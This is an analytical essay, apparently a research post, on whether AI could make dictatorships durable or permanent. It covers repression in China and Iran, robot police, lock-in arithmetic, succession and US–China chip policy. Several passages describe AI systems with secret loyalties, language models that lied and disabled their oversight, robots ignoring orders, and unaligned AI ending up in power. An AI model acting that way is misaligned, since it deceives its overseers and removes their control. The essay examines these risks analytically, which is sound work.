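Repression may still require many people even when AI identifies the targets. If software identifies a hundred organisers, somebody still has to visit them. Better detection can even increase the need for police, because more suspects mean more visits. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei at length. He thinks that millions of informers and spies, many of them unpaid, have done more than cameras or AI to suppress dissent in China. Weber agrees with him that intimidation works best in person. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that social control in China still depends on a dense network of people.

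But some kinds of enforcement no longer require anyone to visit in person. In the autumn of 2024, students in Henan province began riding shared bicycles through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, 65 kilometres away, to eat dumplings for breakfast. Weber recounts that the authorities watched the rides for weeks with drones and cameras but were still shocked when tens of thousands of students joined in. The bicycle companies then announced that they would remotely lock any bicycle ridden outside the permitted area.

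Even then, police closed roads and universities kept students on campus, both of which required people. Remote enforcement works on people who depend on a service the state can switch off, such as train travel, a payment account or bicycle rental. Weber imagines a self-driving car that locks its doors and takes a dissident to the police station. These methods would not disperse a crowd that had walked to a square.

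### Iran in January 2026

Iran shows what a government does when surveillance fails to keep people at home. At the end of December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike over the collapse of the currency, and protests spread across the country within days. The government had plenty of surveillance technology. Its police had used cameras and facial recognition to find women who did not cover their hair, and Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) includes Iran among the states that trade AI tools for repression.

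Millions of people protested anyway. On 8 January the government cut off the internet, which also deprived its police of much of what protesters would have written online. Security forces then shot into the crowds. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted many more. The regime survived the protests because its security forces obeyed their commanders.

This supports Lian's argument but fits poorly with Kotkin's view that enforcers defect when a regime has lost its legitimacy. He had told Patel the year before that perhaps 20% of Iranians supported the regime and that most despised it. If he was right, Iran was an obvious candidate for a political bank run, but none came. A likely reason is that a fifth of Iran's 90 million people is 18 million, more than enough to fill a security force of several hundred thousand with believers. Other members of the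 force may have fired because they expected their comrades to, or because they feared what protesters would do to them if the regime fell. A ruler can apparently stay in power for some time without public support if he has chosen his armed men carefully.

Amodei treats human conscience as the main limit on repression, but it did not stop Iran's forces from killing thousands of people. Robots would have added little to a force so willing to kill. They would add much more where soldiers waver, as they did in Moscow in August 1991. Nobody knows whether soldiers would waver in China, whose army last faced an order to suppress mass protests 37 years ago.

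### What machines do now

In March 2025 police in Binjiang, a district of Hangzhou, introduced a humanoid robot called Bin Xiaoxin. Weber describes it as one of a group of machines that also includes drones, driverless cars and robots on two or four legs. They can recognise faces and patrol at night. The police motto was "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and as of late 2025 Chinese police robots were allowed to identify suspicious behaviour and give people directions, but not to arrest anyone.

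AI has taken over more of the work in command centres. In 2025, the computer company Lenovo launched a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and the cities of Yichang and Wuyishan were to use it first. People still set its goals and approve the important decisions. Weber imagines an officer one day telling such a system to make sure a protest does not happen again. The system would identify the protesters, stop them from using public transport and message their friends to warn them off, and officials would step in only if something unusual happened. Neither city is known to have done this.

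Russia has gone furthest in replacing television presenters. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist, need no salary and will not get arrested. AI presenters also will not protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022 when she ran on to a live Russian news programme with an anti-war sign. A Russian minister has said that AI could replace about half of the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of its federal government's operations within two years. These are plans, and governments often exaggerate their plans for technology. But current AI is best at office work, so it is likely to replace clerks long before it replaces police officers.

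No government has yet put down an uprising with machines in place of soldiers. Aschenbrenner's millions of robotic police and Amodei's swarms of armed drones are forecasts. Weber expects Chinese robots to begin arresting dissidents but gives no date. Arresting someone is difficult for a robot, which may have to climb stairs, get through a locked door and restrain a struggling person without killing them or anyone nearby.

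Killing is technically easier to automate. Armed drones have existed for decades, and some used in the war in Ukraine can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen. Soldiers are most likely to refuse an order to fire on a crowd of their own people, yet this may therefore be one of the first of their tasks that machines could perform. A ruler could benefit from this without replacing a million policemen, provided he had a force that was certain to obey when his rule was most threatened.

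Such a force could also deter human soldiers from defecting without being used. A bank with enough cash to pay the first depositors who panic seldom suffers a run, because the other depositors see no need to hurry. Similarly, a soldier who knows the regime can survive without him has less reason to think his comrades will desert it. Partial replacement could therefore prevent much of the defection that Kotkin describes, well before robots can do everything that police officers do.

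Building an automated force would be dangerous for the ruler. His generals would see that he needed them less each year, and some might decide to remove him while they still could. Chinese officials managed to push back against the anti-corruption system Zero Trust, which threatened only their bribes and their relatives' jobs. Generals who stood to lose their armies would have a stronger motive to resist, and the weapons to do it.

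### A smaller palace guard

Gunitsky and Schneier's main objection to the dictator's plan is that engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the AI systems, and a ruler cannot judge whether the engineers are doing it honestly. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors and auctioned the throne in AD 193.

Engineers could betray a ruler without being detected. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his troops toward Moscow in June 2023, Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might instead rely on software that sorts intercepted calls and camera footage. Engineers who had made a deal with the rebels could delay the software's alerts by a few hours, and the ruler might never learn that the delay was deliberate.

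The Russian government already treats programmers with care. When they began leaving the country after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it offered them exemption from conscription and cheaper mortgages, and cut their employers' taxes. It had to be generous to the whole profession because it could not know which programmers it would need.

A ruler who replaced his soldiers and police with AI would still depend on engineers, but he would be better off than before. A few hundred engineers are far easier to pay well and monitor than two million policemen, and they don't have to confront crowds that include their relatives. But each engineer matters much more than a single soldier, because one who refuses orders might disable every drone. A small group can also plot more easily. The change would therefore reduce the danger from crowds more than the danger from the ruler's own staff, and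 insiders bring down dictators more often than crowds do.

Most dictatorships cannot build advanced AI, and Gunitsky has since extended the argument to those that rent it. The United Arab Emirates' largest AI project is a data centre that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Rulers have long relied on foreigners to guard against coups, because foreigners have no allies among the ruler's local rivals, and Bahrain still recruits many of its police in Pakistan. But an American company has to obey the American government. In June 2026 an export-control order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler whose police depended on those models would have been without them for part of the month.

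A ruler who doesn't want to depend on an American company could download a Chinese model. Nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch off a model running on his own computers, though he would still need imported chips and people to repair the machines. China depends less on foreign companies than other dictatorships do because it has its own AI developers, such as DeepSeek. These companies are private, but the Communist Party can control a company in Hangzhou much more easily than the United Arab Emirates can control one in California.

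More autonomous AI would answer part of the objection. Gunitsky expects AI systems to need engineers for the foreseeable future, although he has spoken to a prominent AI researcher who thinks they will soon run themselves. The researcher may well be right, and a ruler with Amodei's "country of geniuses" would have more good AI engineers than he could use. They could maintain the drones and check one another's work. The ruler could guard against a fault in one system by having a different developer's system inspect it, much as China's leaders have rival security agencies watch each other.

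This would free the ruler from relying on the engineers who maintain his systems, but not from the influence of those who built them. People would have decided how the first machines behaved before he could do without human help.

### Whether the machines would be loyal

The case for trusting machines is that they lack the usual motives for betrayal. An algorithm has no family to protect and cannot be bribed or frightened. Weber points out that cameras and robots do not try to win promotion or avoid punishment, "at least not yet", so Chinese leaders feel they get more accurate information from them than from officials.

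But lacking these motives does not make a machine loyal to a particular ruler. A robot army that obeys whoever holds the right credentials will obey a usurper as soon as he has them. Human guards might hesitate, out of affection for the old ruler or fear that the new one would punish them. Replacing soldiers with obedient machines could therefore make a coup more tempting, since the winner would get the whole army at once without having to persuade anyone in it.

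Forethought describes a less visible danger called secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its official purpose while working for one person or a small group, as a spy does. Developers can derive an entire AI workforce from a few systems, so a hidden loyalty in those few could spread to all of it. Forethought thinks the people most likely to arrange this are the leaders of AI projects, particularly if they have replaced their own staff with AI that answers only to them. It is mainly worried about democracies, but a dictator should worry too, because his robots might work perfectly for years and then obey whoever built them.

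Machines could also go wrong without anyone planning it. Weber notes that language models have already lied and disabled their oversight mechanisms, and he wonders whether a police robot might learn to ignore orders that got in the way of catching people. If the robots were copies of a single model, they would probably all fail in the same circumstances. If they all refused the same order, the ruler would have no others to call on, whereas Deng could turn to other generals in 1989.

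Whether AI would lack human scruples, as Amodei expects, depends on how its developers train it. They already train commercial models to refuse some harmful requests, and they could train police robots not to fire on unarmed people. But a government that has its own copy of a model can retrain it. Such refusals would therefore protect people only where the developer keeps control of the model and can defy the government, and no Chinese company can do both.

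### Rulers who need fewer workers

Citizens can also put pressure on a government by refusing to work. Kotkin told Patel that the tsars faced a version of what Huntington called the king's dilemma. They needed a modern navy, which required steel mills, workers and engineers, but the workers went on strike and the engineers acquired political ideas. Kotkin thinks the governments of China, Russia and Iran have the same problem today.

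If AI can design ships and run steel mills, a government could have a navy without the troublesome workers and engineers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human labour, and that people could gradually lose this influence as AI replaces them, without anyone having to seize power.

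Strikes have helped bring down dictatorships, as in Czechoslovakia in 1989. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* cites an argument that democracy took hold in Tunisia after 2011, but not in Egypt, partly because Tunisia had a large, independent labour union that could pressure the new government. A union has much less power if employers can replace its members with software, and Forethought warns that AI workers could make strikes against a coup ineffective.

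Kotkin rejects the common view that Chinese citizens have a bargain with the party, accepting its rule in return for rising living standards. He argues that they cannot take the party to court when it fails to deliver, and that it responds to their complaints with batons. Even without a legal claim, citizens have some practical leverage because the party needs them to work and pay taxes. It would lose that reason to treat them well if AI did most of the work. Xu's finding about digital surveillance and public spending suggests that officials do cut back when they have less to fear from the public.

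Countries that live on oil give some idea of what might follow, since their rulers get most of their money without taxing labour. Kuwait provides its citizens with free health care and well-paid government jobs. In Equatorial Guinea, the same president has ruled since 1979 and most people have remained poor. Oil wealth seems to let a ruler choose whether to look after his people. Fear of revolt is one reason to do so, and a ruler with machines that could reliably put down revolts would be less afraid of them.

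China is a long way from this point. Its workforce is shrinking, so for now the party needs more workers than it will have. That gives it a strong reason to automate quickly, whatever it thinks about dissent. AI seems likely to replace clerks and factory workers well before it replaces police. If it does, the party could face millions of newly unemployed people while still relying on human police, some of whom would have relatives among the unemployed.

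## How long an AI-enabled dictatorship could last

People who say that AI will keep dictators in power may mean any of three things. AI could make a regime somewhat more durable, as a better police force would. It could make a regime outlast every past dictatorship. Or it could make a regime permanent. Most research findings on surveillance and propaganda bear only on the first claim.

### Fifty years and for ever

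If a regime has the same chance *r* of breaking down every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. With a yearly risk of 2%, it has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. If AI cut that risk by nine-tenths, to 0.2%, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting 50 years, and most people born under it could expect to live under it all their lives. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be only 13.5%.

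| Yearly risk | 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 1 in 600 million | almost nil |
| 0.2% | 90% | 82% | 13.5% | 1 in 500 million |
| 0.02% | 99% | 98% | 82% | 13.5% |

A regime with a 0.2% risk of falling each year would have an 86% chance of outlasting the Soviet Communist Party, which ruled for 74 years, but only about a 30% chance of matching the six centuries of the Ottoman dynasty. It would still be practically certain to fall eventually.

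For a regime to have a chance of lasting forever, its yearly risk of collapse has to keep falling quickly towards zero. If the risk were 1% for 50 years, 0.1% for the next 500 and 0.01% for the 5,000 after that, the regime would have about a 61% chance of surviving each period and a 22% chance of surviving all three. If that pattern continued, it would eventually collapse. If the risk instead started at 2% and fell steadily, halving every 20 years, the regime would have about a 55% chance of never collapsing, and nearly all of the danger would come in its first century.

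No real regime faces the same risk every year. New regimes are usually in more danger than established ones, and dangerous years tend to cluster. Smith (2023) tests a theory in which revolts and coups may become more likely when people believe that a leader's health is failing. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance of falling in an ordinary year but a 20% chance in the year a leader dies, which happens every 20 years. The average annual risk is just under 2%, but about half of the total comes from the years when a leader dies. If AI made those years as safe as the others, the regime's chance of lasting 50 years would rise from about 40% to about 60%. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be about 1 in 23,000.

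Nobody could confirm that a regime was permanent by watching it. Even a regime with a 3% chance of falling each year has about a 5% chance of surviving for a century, so we would learn little about the next thousand years from a hundred years of stability.

### How the risk might keep falling

The most careful argument for permanence is in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They define lock-in as the point when an important feature of the long-term future, such as the values of those in power, goes from being uncertain to being predictable. A feature that stays fixed for millions of years counts, even if it eventually changes.

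A ruler could achieve all this in stages. He could first make his regime safe for a few decades, then use that time to develop systems that make it safe for a few centuries. The yearly risk to the regime could keep falling this way, and a ruler might start the process without deciding to rule forever.

To last, a regime has to remember what its founder wanted. Written records do this badly because the founder can't answer questions about them after he dies. An AI that had spent years discussing his wishes with him could answer questions about cases he never thought of. Suppose he had banned rival parties, and two centuries later people began settling their disputes through networks of AI agents. The stored AI could rule on whether such a network was a party.

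Computers can also keep such a record almost perfectly. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being damaged, and a computer goes by the majority of three copies, it will be wrong about one time in 3,400. With nine copies, it will be wrong about one time in 80 million.

A harder problem is that an AI must keep learning to be useful, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping an untouched copy of the original system and starting it afresh for each difficult decision. Several copies could review the evidence in different orders and then vote. The regime could also reset its working systems often, and use systems with less exposure to new ideas to check those with more. If an argument kept corrupting its systems, the regime could ban that argument. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophy, and even technological progress, altogether.

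An AI-enabled dictatorship would also have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues consider using AI to watch every person as attentively as a human guard would. In 2022, renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching China's 1.4 billion people around the clock would cost about six times the country's output. But computing has been getting cheaper by a factor of between 6 and 300 every decade, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to about 6% of output. Finnveden and colleagues think that much lighter surveillance would probably be enough.

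Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such a regime could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions, if two demanding conditions are met. Somebody has to solve the alignment problem well enough to build AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given. The regime also has to start out with uncontested military and economic dominance, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. They claim only that permanence would be feasible, not that it is likely. They are fairly confident that goals could be stored and that a dominant regime could be defended. They are less sure that drift could be prevented, because although they know of no decisive objection, they cannot rule out every way drift might happen.

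### Succession

The economist Bryan Caplan raised the possibility of permanent dictatorship earlier, in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), he wrote that the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones did not last long. He asked whether their short duration was inherent or just luck.

Caplan thought totalitarian regimes had ended in two ways. Foreign armies destroyed some, and in others a new leader relaxed the system after a dictator's death, as Khrushchev did after Stalin and Deng did after Mao. He argued that new leaders did this largely because they could see that freer countries were doing better. Dictatorships therefore face what he called the "totalitarian dilemma". If a dictatorship keeps its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, it falls behind its rivals, but if it lets them learn about that world, they may lose faith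 in the system.

A reader's comment on Econlib gives another reason successors tend to be milder. A brutal founder gets rid of anyone nearly as ruthless as himself, so only gentler people are left when he dies. North Korea may have avoided this by keeping power in one family, though other readers doubted that sons reliably inherit their fathers' brutality.

It is not clear how much succession matters in general. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Colleagues or crowds remove many dictators long before old age would. But the average includes many generals who ruled only briefly. Stalin and Mao had already defeated everyone who might have removed them, so death was the main thing that could still end their rule.

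Some rulers have tried to extend their lives. Kim Il-sung, the founder of North Korea, had transfusions of young people's blood, according to 80,000 Hours, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on longevity research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. AI might speed up medical research enough for a later attempt to succeed.

A regime could instead choose its future leaders more carefully. In a passage reprinted in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan suggested that it might use genetic testing to keep independent thinkers out of the party. He wrote that a more ambitious regime could take over reproduction and breed loyal citizens, and that before long a secret sceptic would have hardly any chance of reaching the top. An older version of the 80,000 Hours profile mentions a simpler method, screening officials with lie detectors, which machine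 learning may improve.

But Gorbachev took the official ideals seriously, so he would have passed a test of belief in communism. Examiners might have learned more by asking what he thought of the Prague Spring, but they would have needed to know in advance that this was the opinion that mattered. Some of his views also changed after he took office.

In the most radical solution, described by 80,000 Hours, an AI inherits the dictator's army and police. Chinese history suggests why control of the army is the essential part. In February 1977, five months after Mao's death, his successor Hua Guofeng committed the party to upholding all of Mao's decisions and following all of his instructions. Within two years, Deng and his allies had pushed this policy aside. Deng knew well enough what Mao would have wanted, so an AI that could only say exactly what that was would not have stopped them, though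 one that commanded the troops might have.

The dictator would have to hand that command to the AI system while he was still alive, or arrange for the system to take it when he died. His colleagues could then expect to take orders from the system for the rest of their lives. Like generals who see robots replacing their troops, they would have good reason to remove him before the system was ready. If they obtained its passwords instead, the regime would face an ordinary succession struggle.

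### Splits, second thoughts and faults

An AI successor would be easier to arrange if the leaders could agree on it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people with different aims could build an AI to enforce a compromise between them. Two factions in a politburo might, for example, agree to share appointments equally and give the AI enough force to punish whichever cheated. Past rulers could only promise to share power, and their colleagues often had good reason not to believe them. So AI might prevent some splits among leaders that have nothing to do with loyalty or surveillance.

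The factions would still have to trust the people who built the system and believe that the bargain would hold when circumstances changed. A faction that expected to grow stronger would not want to fix its share permanently.

Even a single ruler can change his mind about what he wanted to lock in. If China's leaders had locked in the one-child policy, machines would still be enforcing it, long after the leaders began to worry that the country had too few children. An AI system with a stored copy of the leaders' judgement might have changed the policy in time, but a system with the discretion to do that could also change things the leaders wanted to keep.

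Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution that they could never alter themselves. If the ruler keeps the power to alter it, the regime can end because he changes his mind, as rulers often have. A longer life might make him more set in his ways, but it would also give him more time to reconsider. The regime is permanent only if neither he nor anyone who inherits his powers ever decides to end it.

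Technical faults threaten stored data less than they threaten the system as a whole. Keeping nine copies of the data protects against damage that strikes each copy separately, but not against a mistake in the original or an attack that reaches all nine. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about defending a dominant regime is cybersecurity, because a hack might cause worldwide harm in a very centralised world but could not in a more divided one.

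Even a serious failure might not free anybody. If the ruler's AI stopped obeying him, he might lose power to the AI rather than to the public. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a world which built very capable AI without solving alignment would probably end up ruled by it. The dictatorship would be over, but its subjects would be no better able to change their government.

### One country among rivals

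Most estimates of permanent dictatorship are about the whole world. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours quotes him as lowering that estimate to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and raising it to 25% if it falls to one. The gap partly reflects the weight he gave to foreign rivals, but some of it follows from the definition, since a world of many separate countries has no world government. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that even he would say readers who feared for their own future were taking him too seriously.

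80,000 Hours made its own estimate for roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses:

- a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible;
- a 25% chance that some leader or group tries it;
- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds, which requires a decisive advantage over rivals.

The result is about 0.3%. It is this low mainly because 80,000 Hours estimates that an attempt would have only a 5% chance of success, in part because it expects the rest of the world to resist. If that chance were 50%, the result would be about 3%.

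The calculation fits poorly with another part of the same analysis, which describes a case in which "one country is lost" because its government uses AI to entrench itself at home. That government would not need to invent the technology, since it could buy, copy or steal it. 80,000 Hours thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. But a government that only wants to stay in power at home does not need a decisive advantage over its rivals, so the 0.3% figure is of little use for judging this case, the one that matters most for China.

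A dictatorship can last a very long time without dominating the world. North Korea's government has lasted 78 years beside a far richer and freer South Korea, and its nuclear weapons make an invasion unlikely. AI could also ease Caplan's dilemma, because if machines could do a country's research, its future leaders would have less need to study abroad or read foreign books.

Even a small yearly risk from foreign rivals would make a permanent dictatorship unlikely. If rivals had a 0.1% chance each year of bringing down a regime, through war, sabotage or the example they set, the regime would have at most about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 10,000.

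Rivals also make it harder to use the methods that are supposed to prevent drift. A regime that rules the world can reset its machines, ban troublesome ideas and use slow, thoroughly tested AI, because nobody is allowed to build anything better. Finnveden and colleagues rely on this when they argue that such a regime would need to solve only an easier version of the alignment problem. A regime with rivals has to keep up with them, so it must adopt new systems before it fully understands them, and each one brings another risk of a hidden flaw or a disloyal engineer. If it stops to test them fully, it risks falling behind, as Japan did. Finnveden and colleagues recall that Japan gave up guns almost completely while it was isolated, until an American fleet arrived in 1853. The shogunate fell fifteen years later.

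A regime could be permanent without ruling the world if defence became so much easier than attack that even a far more advanced country could not threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues consider this possibility for civilisations on different planets, but it could apply to countries too. A dictatorship could then stagnate safely behind its borders. Nobody knows whether technology will favour defence that much, and the advantage would have to last for ever.

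If every great power were a dictatorship, the freer countries that Caplan thought undermined faith in the system would be gone, but the danger of war would remain. In a piece on Econlib about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, he doubted that Orwell's three superpowers would start a nuclear war and then all stop in time. He thought the first leader to suggest a ceasefire would probably be denounced as a traitor.

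A regime that controlled the world's economy would not have these problems, and some researchers think AI could produce one. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that keeps reinforcing itself and so becomes lasting dominance. If no one gains such an advantage, a dictatorship may still last for centuries in one country, but the conditions for the strongest version of lock-in will be missing.

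### Whether anything lasts without legitimacy

Kotkin would reject the idea of a permanent dictatorship, since he told Patel that only power "rooted in the people" is permanent. Patel objected that harsh repression often seems to work. He said Stalin kept power without strong growth in the 1920s and 1930s, while the tsar fell in 1917 even though the economy had been growing. Kotkin answered that both systems are gone and that both lacked legitimacy.

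The fall of past dictatorships doesn't show that they lacked the consent of their people, since many democracies have fallen too, including the Weimar Republic. Every old dictatorship eventually fell, as we would expect if they all depended on human soldiers, so their history can't show what would happen to a dictatorship that didn't need them.

Kotkin's bank-run analogy explains how a dictatorship can collapse when people stop obeying, which is a good reason to doubt that any existing dictatorship is permanent. But the argument for lock-in supposes that machines have taken over the enforcers' jobs. Kotkin's argument assumes that people still hold those jobs, which is the point in dispute, so it doesn't show that a permanent dictatorship is impossible in principle.

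The argument could be repaired by showing that a regime will always need some people's willing cooperation. The best candidates now are engineers and the workers who make chips and run power stations. If AI replaced them too, public opinion would matter only if it influenced the few people who could still give the machines new orders. Gorbachev held a comparable position in the Soviet Union, and he began *glasnost* without being forced to, because he thought the system ought to be better than it was.

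## What the argument implies for competition between the United States and China

The United States leads China in AI, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares publicly available models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 130 days when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. American export controls were in force throughout, and on this measure the gap did not widen.

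Other measures show a larger gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best downloadable model, China's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In July, the blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that an earlier Kimi was about six months behind, because it did better on tests than in ordinary use. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that more progress happens in each one. President Trump told reporters in September that the lead was at least a year. Laboratories in both countries also have unreleased models, so outsiders cannot measure the true gap.

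The difference in compute is much wider. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers in July because demand exceeded its compute.

### Chips and summits

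Since October 2022, the United States has barred sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have smuggled some in and rented others in foreign data centres. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to limit Chinese companies' renting of computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil,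 where officials see a high risk of smuggling, will also generally need licences.

The H200 is the best chip that China may still buy, and it requires a licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that few orders have come in because China is trying to build its own chips.

Diplomacy has been friendlier than the chip rules. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Some AI safety advocates had hoped for an agreement to slow down, but Trump said that he and Xi were content to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Hindustan Times' *What Donald Trump’s meeting with Xi Jinping has—and hasn’t—achieved* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three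 days after the new chip rule, and agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. None of the announced agreements concerns how a government uses AI on its own citizens.

### Anthropic's case for a lead

Even if AI can entrench a dictatorship, the conclusion that the United States must stay ahead depends on three further claims: that a lead would deny China's government something it needs for repression or conquest, that American policy can produce such a lead, and that the benefits of the lead would outweigh the harm to safety and to freedom at home.

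Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes two versions of the year 2028, when Anthropic expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In one, Washington has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the lead growing. Democracies use this lead to repair their own software and set rules for AI, and Chinese companies sell little outside a small group of autocracies.

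In the other scenario, which Anthropic warns against, Washington has left the gaps open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China deploys them faster than its rivals do. Chinese hackers have broken into critical infrastructure in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba have built data centres across poorer parts of the world. China does not need to be ahead for this to happen, and the scenario looks much like the present gap lasting two more years.

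Anthropic wants the US government to spend more on stopping smugglers, restrict rented chips, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and its maintenance. It also wants the government to act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model, and to support exports of American AI. The November rule adopted much of the proposal on rented chips.

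Anthropic's and Nvidia's views of the national interest both match their commercial interests. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and DeepSeek, which these policies would weaken. Nvidia would benefit from selling more chips to China, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November, repeatedly argued that such sales would also benefit the United States.

It is doubtful that the United States can achieve a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. But the United States already has about seven times as much by Epoch's figures, and that has given it a lead of a few months.

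Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have stayed close by smuggling, renting and copying. It also expects the advantage in compute to matter more as AI takes over AI research, since a laboratory with more chips can run more automated researchers. Both points are plausible, but catching up is usually easier than leading because a follower already knows which approaches work, and closing the loopholes would not change that. It seems reasonable to expect tighter controls to lengthen the lead somewhat, though a two-year lead would be surprising.

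### What a lead would do for people in China

Much of the repression that worries people does not require a frontier model. Suppose a billion people each write 2,000 tokens a day, or about 1,500 English words. A mid-sized model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time performs about 60 billion calculations per token, or 1.2 × 10²³ a day for all that text. An Nvidia H200 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so about 3,500 of them could process everything those people wrote. Huawei's chips are weaker, but the company makes hundreds of thousands a year.

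Monitoring cameras would take far more chips than reading messages. If the same model processed one image per second from each of 500 million cameras, at 250 tokens per image, it would need about 19 million chips. A model a tenth of the size that processed one image every ten seconds would need about 190,000. A chip shortage therefore probably cannot stop the police from reading messages, but it could limit how many cameras they can monitor with AI. This is consistent with the American view that a lack of chips slowed Geedge's work on predicting dissent.

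An American lead might matter more for obedient robot police, which do not exist yet. But a two-year lead would delay them in China by only two years, unless the United States used that time to change what China does afterwards.

Advocates of an American lead in AI are vague about how it would restrain China's government. Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States "significant leverage" over China on trade and AI governance. That leverage might help secure limits on weapons, since other countries can sometimes observe weapons and have their own reasons to demand limits. China's leaders seem much less likely to accept foreign inspectors in their police stations, because they regard control at home as a matter of survival.

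Anthropic also hopes that the leading models will be built to be harder for dictators to use for repression. That could work on governments that rent American AI, because an American company can refuse to serve them or cut off their access, but China has its own models.

### Surveillance exports

If China's rule over its own people doesn't threaten anyone else, an American lead in AI would have little to protect. One reply is that China sells its methods abroad. Anthropic asserts in a single sentence that these exports have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent, though better evidence exists.

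The leaked Geedge documents showed that the company had sold its version of the Great Firewall to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, whose army seized power in 2021. Another study by the "AI-tocracy" economists examined international trade in facial recognition. It found that dictatorships and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy the technology from China, particularly in years of unrest. It did not find this bias in purchases of AI from the United States. Political institutions in the same countries tended to worsen around the time of the purchases, though a government frightened by protests might have cracked down even without Chinese cameras.

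The trade in surveillance technology has not depended on having the best AI models. Customers wanted something cheap that worked. China is also not the only supplier. Journalists and dissidents in many countries have found Pegasus, a spyware program from the Israeli company NSO Group, on their phones. An American lead in frontier models would not affect most of this trade.

Chip controls might limit how much AI infrastructure China can supply to foreign governments. Anthropic points out that China can export its older chips partly because Chinese companies use American ones, whether bought, smuggled or rented. If those companies lost access to American chips, Huawei would have fewer of its own to spare for foreign data centres. The two countries are already competing for these customers. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Huawei bid to build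 AI data centres for the Egyptian government and that Washington scrambled to make a counteroffer. Egypt would have the same government whichever bid won, but an American supplier could threaten to withdraw if Washington wanted it to. Any dictator with enough chips can still download Kimi, a Chinese AI model, for free.

### Military power

The other, stronger reply concerns conquest. China's leaders need not want to rule the world for this to be a danger, because they already claim Taiwan, a democracy of about 23 million people, as part of their country. If AI helped China to take the island, or to persuade the United States not to defend it, the Chinese Communist Party would gain millions of subjects who can now vote their government out. Hong Kong's recent history is a fair indication of how the party would govern them.

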